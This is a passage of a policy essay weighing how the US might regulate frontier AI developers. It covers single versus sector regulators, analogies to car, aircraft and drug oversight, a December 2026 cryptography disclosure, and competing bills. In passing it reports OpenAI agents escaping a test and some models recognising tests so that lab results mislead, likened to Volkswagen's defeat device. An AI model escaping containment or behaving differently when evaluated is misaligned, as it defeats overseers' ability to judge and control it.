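A single agency also means that companies and politicians have only one body to influence. When the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, Britain's AISI could still test the same companies' models. But having many bodies does not make each of them harder to influence. CAISI was easy to sideline because it had about 30 staff and no statute of its own. A larger agency created by Congress would have been better protected.

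### The case for one regulator

A general-purpose model is not confined to one sector. The same model can write to a bank's customers, advise a nurse and find flaws in a power company's software, and its developer finishes training it before anyone knows about most of its uses. This is a convincing argument for having one regulator of frontier developers, but a weak one for having that regulator oversee every use of AI. The EU partly separates these jobs. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules.

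Sector regulation also leaves gaps. No regulator of banks, hospitals or aircraft would have had a reason to inspect the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, because OpenAI had not sold the prototype to anyone. A single regulator could have a general duty that covered such tests. Congress could instead give that duty to an existing agency, but someone would first have to notice the gap.

A single regulator can still miss problems it is responsible for catching. Britain had one regulator for nearly all financial firms in 2007, when customers queued to withdraw their money from the bank Northern Rock. The regulator later admitted that it had supervised the bank poorly.

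Separate agencies also fight over who is in charge. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a "knife fight" in spring 2026 between the Commerce Department, national security officials and aides who thought any regulation could slow American companies. The Office of the National Cyber Director proposed putting a large AI evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. Commerce officials objected that companies would be less willing to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon.

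Creating a single regulator would not have settled that dispute by itself. The officials disagreed about whether testing was a civilian job or an intelligence one, and some opposed any regulation. They would probably have fought over which department got the new agency. A statute could settle the question for longer than an executive order, but only if Congress agreed on the answer.

The shortage of experts is a better argument for putting them in one place. Less than 1% of AI PhDs go into government, according to the Cato Institute's Kevin Frazier in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Axios also cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan, more than five times its current funding. A shared testing institute would use scarce experts nearly as well as a single regulator would,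 but only if other regulators had to consider its findings, and no one in the US government currently has to consider CAISI's.

### How cars, aircraft and medicines divide the work

In several older industries the manufacturer does most of the testing, but a public body sets the requirements and can act when a product fails. The table shows how this works in the United States.

| Product | Who does most of the testing | What must happen before sale | What the public body can do afterwards |
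|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Carmaker | The carmaker certifies that the car meets federal standards | Order a recall |
| Airliners | Manufacturer | The FAA approves the design | Ground the aircraft |
| Medicines | Drug company | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug | Require new warnings or withdraw approval |
| Frontier models | Developer | Nothing under federal law | Use powers meant for other purposes, such as export controls |

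The car industry has the lightest of these systems for established products. Carmakers don't need a regulator's approval for each new model, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars from dealers and tests them itself. This makes it hard for a carmaker to prepare a car specially for the test. An AI regulator would similarly need to test the version of a model that customers use.

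A regulator would need to watch how AI models behave outside tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. American researchers had helped expose the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Some AI models can also recognise tests, so their good laboratory results may be weak evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

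The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX shows the risk of relying too much on the manufacturer. The FAA lets some Boeing employees carry out certification work on its behalf. FAA staff did not fully understand flight-control software that Boeing had made more powerful during development, and which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about such systems. AI developers can do most of the testing, but a regulator needs a right to their information and enough experts to challenge it.

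Medicines have the strictest system. Drug companies run the clinical trials, often after agreeing with the FDA on what the trials should measure, and the FDA can refuse approval if the results are poor. It usually aims to review a new drug in 10 to 12 months. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, so it would be hard to review every release for that long. A regulator could reserve longer reviews for models with new and dangerous capabilities.

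Each of these industries has one main American safety regulator, but nobody regulates all three. This lends some support to having one regulator for frontier developers and leaving AI in cars and medical devices to the agencies that already oversee those products.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In December 2026, several companies and agencies had to deal with mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects online communication. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

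The government made the first announcement on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer algorithms should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. They also rely on different mathematics, so they do not share the weaknesses the companies found. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

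Britain's NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that it was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He expected the threat to remain a matter of national security and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

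This division of labour worked partly because each organisation did a job it already knew. The companies found the weaknesses, the NSA advised the operators of classified networks, and the NCSC advised Britain. NIST had the most important job and had done much of the work years earlier. It began developing post-quantum standards in 2016 and published the first in 2024. Without those standards, officials could have warned people of the danger but would have had no replacement to recommend.

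The organisations also had similar interests. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the same cryptography as everyone else, and have brought their own move to the new standards forward to the first half of 2027. Telling the government did not require either company to give up a product. The NSA and its partners wrote that leading companies "have the responsibility to provide safe, secure, and resilient services", and that the administration would support them in doing so. That arrangement suits companies that want to cooperate, but it would be less reliable if a company stood to lose a profitable model.

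Public communication was the weakest part of the response. The government's warning on 2 December was vague and easy to confuse with separate research that Anthropic had published on 30 November about the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) criticised NIST for saying very little, although it is responsible for civilian cryptography standards. NIST's statement of 3 December named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private discoveries. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to switch quickly.

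The deadlines are also inconsistent. The NCSC still wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, while NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms. Whitehouse said that the British deadlines "aren't optional", but the NCSC has no general power to enforce them. A company operating in both countries may reasonably wonder which date to follow. The agencies shared secret information well but had not agreed on what to tell other organisations to do.

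Officials still have not said which algorithms are affected, how an attack would work or whether it would need a quantum computer. Soghoian described some informed guesses. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", but cryptographers sometimes use that word for attacks that are not yet practical. Keeping the method secret gives defenders time, but businesses can't tell which systems to replace first until they know which algorithms are affected.

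Outsiders cannot check how promptly Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. The public also does not know whether the NSA had already found the same weaknesses. Soghoian raised this possibility without offering evidence, and noted that the government's process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws probably does not cover mathematical attacks. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, so it can benefit from a flaw that stays secret. These conflicting roles are a good reason to involve people outside the intelligence agencies in disclosure decisions.

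### Who could stop a release under the current proposals

Nobody had to block a model's release in December, but a law on frontier models would have to say who can. Bailey (2026) argued in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the United States needs to settle who decides, on what evidence, with what notice and with what recourse. Current proposals differ widely on these questions.

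| Proposal | Who would examine models | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, by agreement with developers | It would gain no new power to do so |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Private auditors with a government licence | Not on the auditors' advice, which developers could reject |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators, who would need no licence | Yes, if it could show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
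| Super Intelligence Force | Not announced | Trump has announced no such power |

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee advanced in June, would mainly stop an administration from abolishing CAISI without asking Congress. But the bill's $20 million would be less than a quarter of what the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs. Transformer reported that lawmakers wanted to offer more, but a House rule prevented them from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending.

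The bill would also order a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because the Commerce Department's main task is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and Congress replaced it with separate bodies for the two jobs.

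The draft Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go further. It proposes $100 million for CAISI and would move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee independent organisations that audit models. Frontier companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

Licensing would improve on the September accord, under which companies can choose any outside auditor. An auditor that ignored obvious problems could presumably lose its licence. But auditors would have a reason to be lenient if developers still chose and paid them. By July, the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because of its section on overriding state laws, although Transformer wrote that lawmakers might revive the plan for licensed auditors after the midterm elections.

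In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite its proposal's wording on state laws. The proposal would give companies a chance to have a court examine the government's evidence and hear their reply, which Anthropic itself did not get in June.

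The main weakness of Anthropic's bill is the word "imminent". Suppose a test shows that a new model would make it much easier for a novice to build a biological weapon. If nobody has tried to build one yet, a judge might decide the danger is serious but not imminent. By the time someone tries, it could be too late to withdraw the model. A better law would let officials delay a release for a few weeks on strong evidence of severe risk, and require a court's approval for a longer ban. The draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would also let the federal government block unsafe models.

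Any such power needs an agreed measure of how serious a danger is. Bailey proposes scoring the risks of models, much as security experts score software flaws, and deciding in advance what the government should do at each level. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have already drafted a scoring method. A source told Axios that a common scale for jailbreaks might have prevented the export controls on Anthropic. Companies can help design the scale, but the government should set the threshold, as it should for a limit on perplexity.

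The Super Intelligence Force started work in October. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026), but it has announced no penalty. When Trump created the force, he did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Companies may report anyway because they saw what happened to Anthropic, but they cannot know what will happen if they don't.

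The task force could still be a useful coordinator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by the NSA's former chief AI officer Vinh Nguyen, argues that self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust also require government involvement. But none of the four leaders Trump named comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and imposed the export controls on Anthropic. The task force would need that department's cooperation to settle which agency does what. It could then publish a list showing developers whom to call about each kind of incident.
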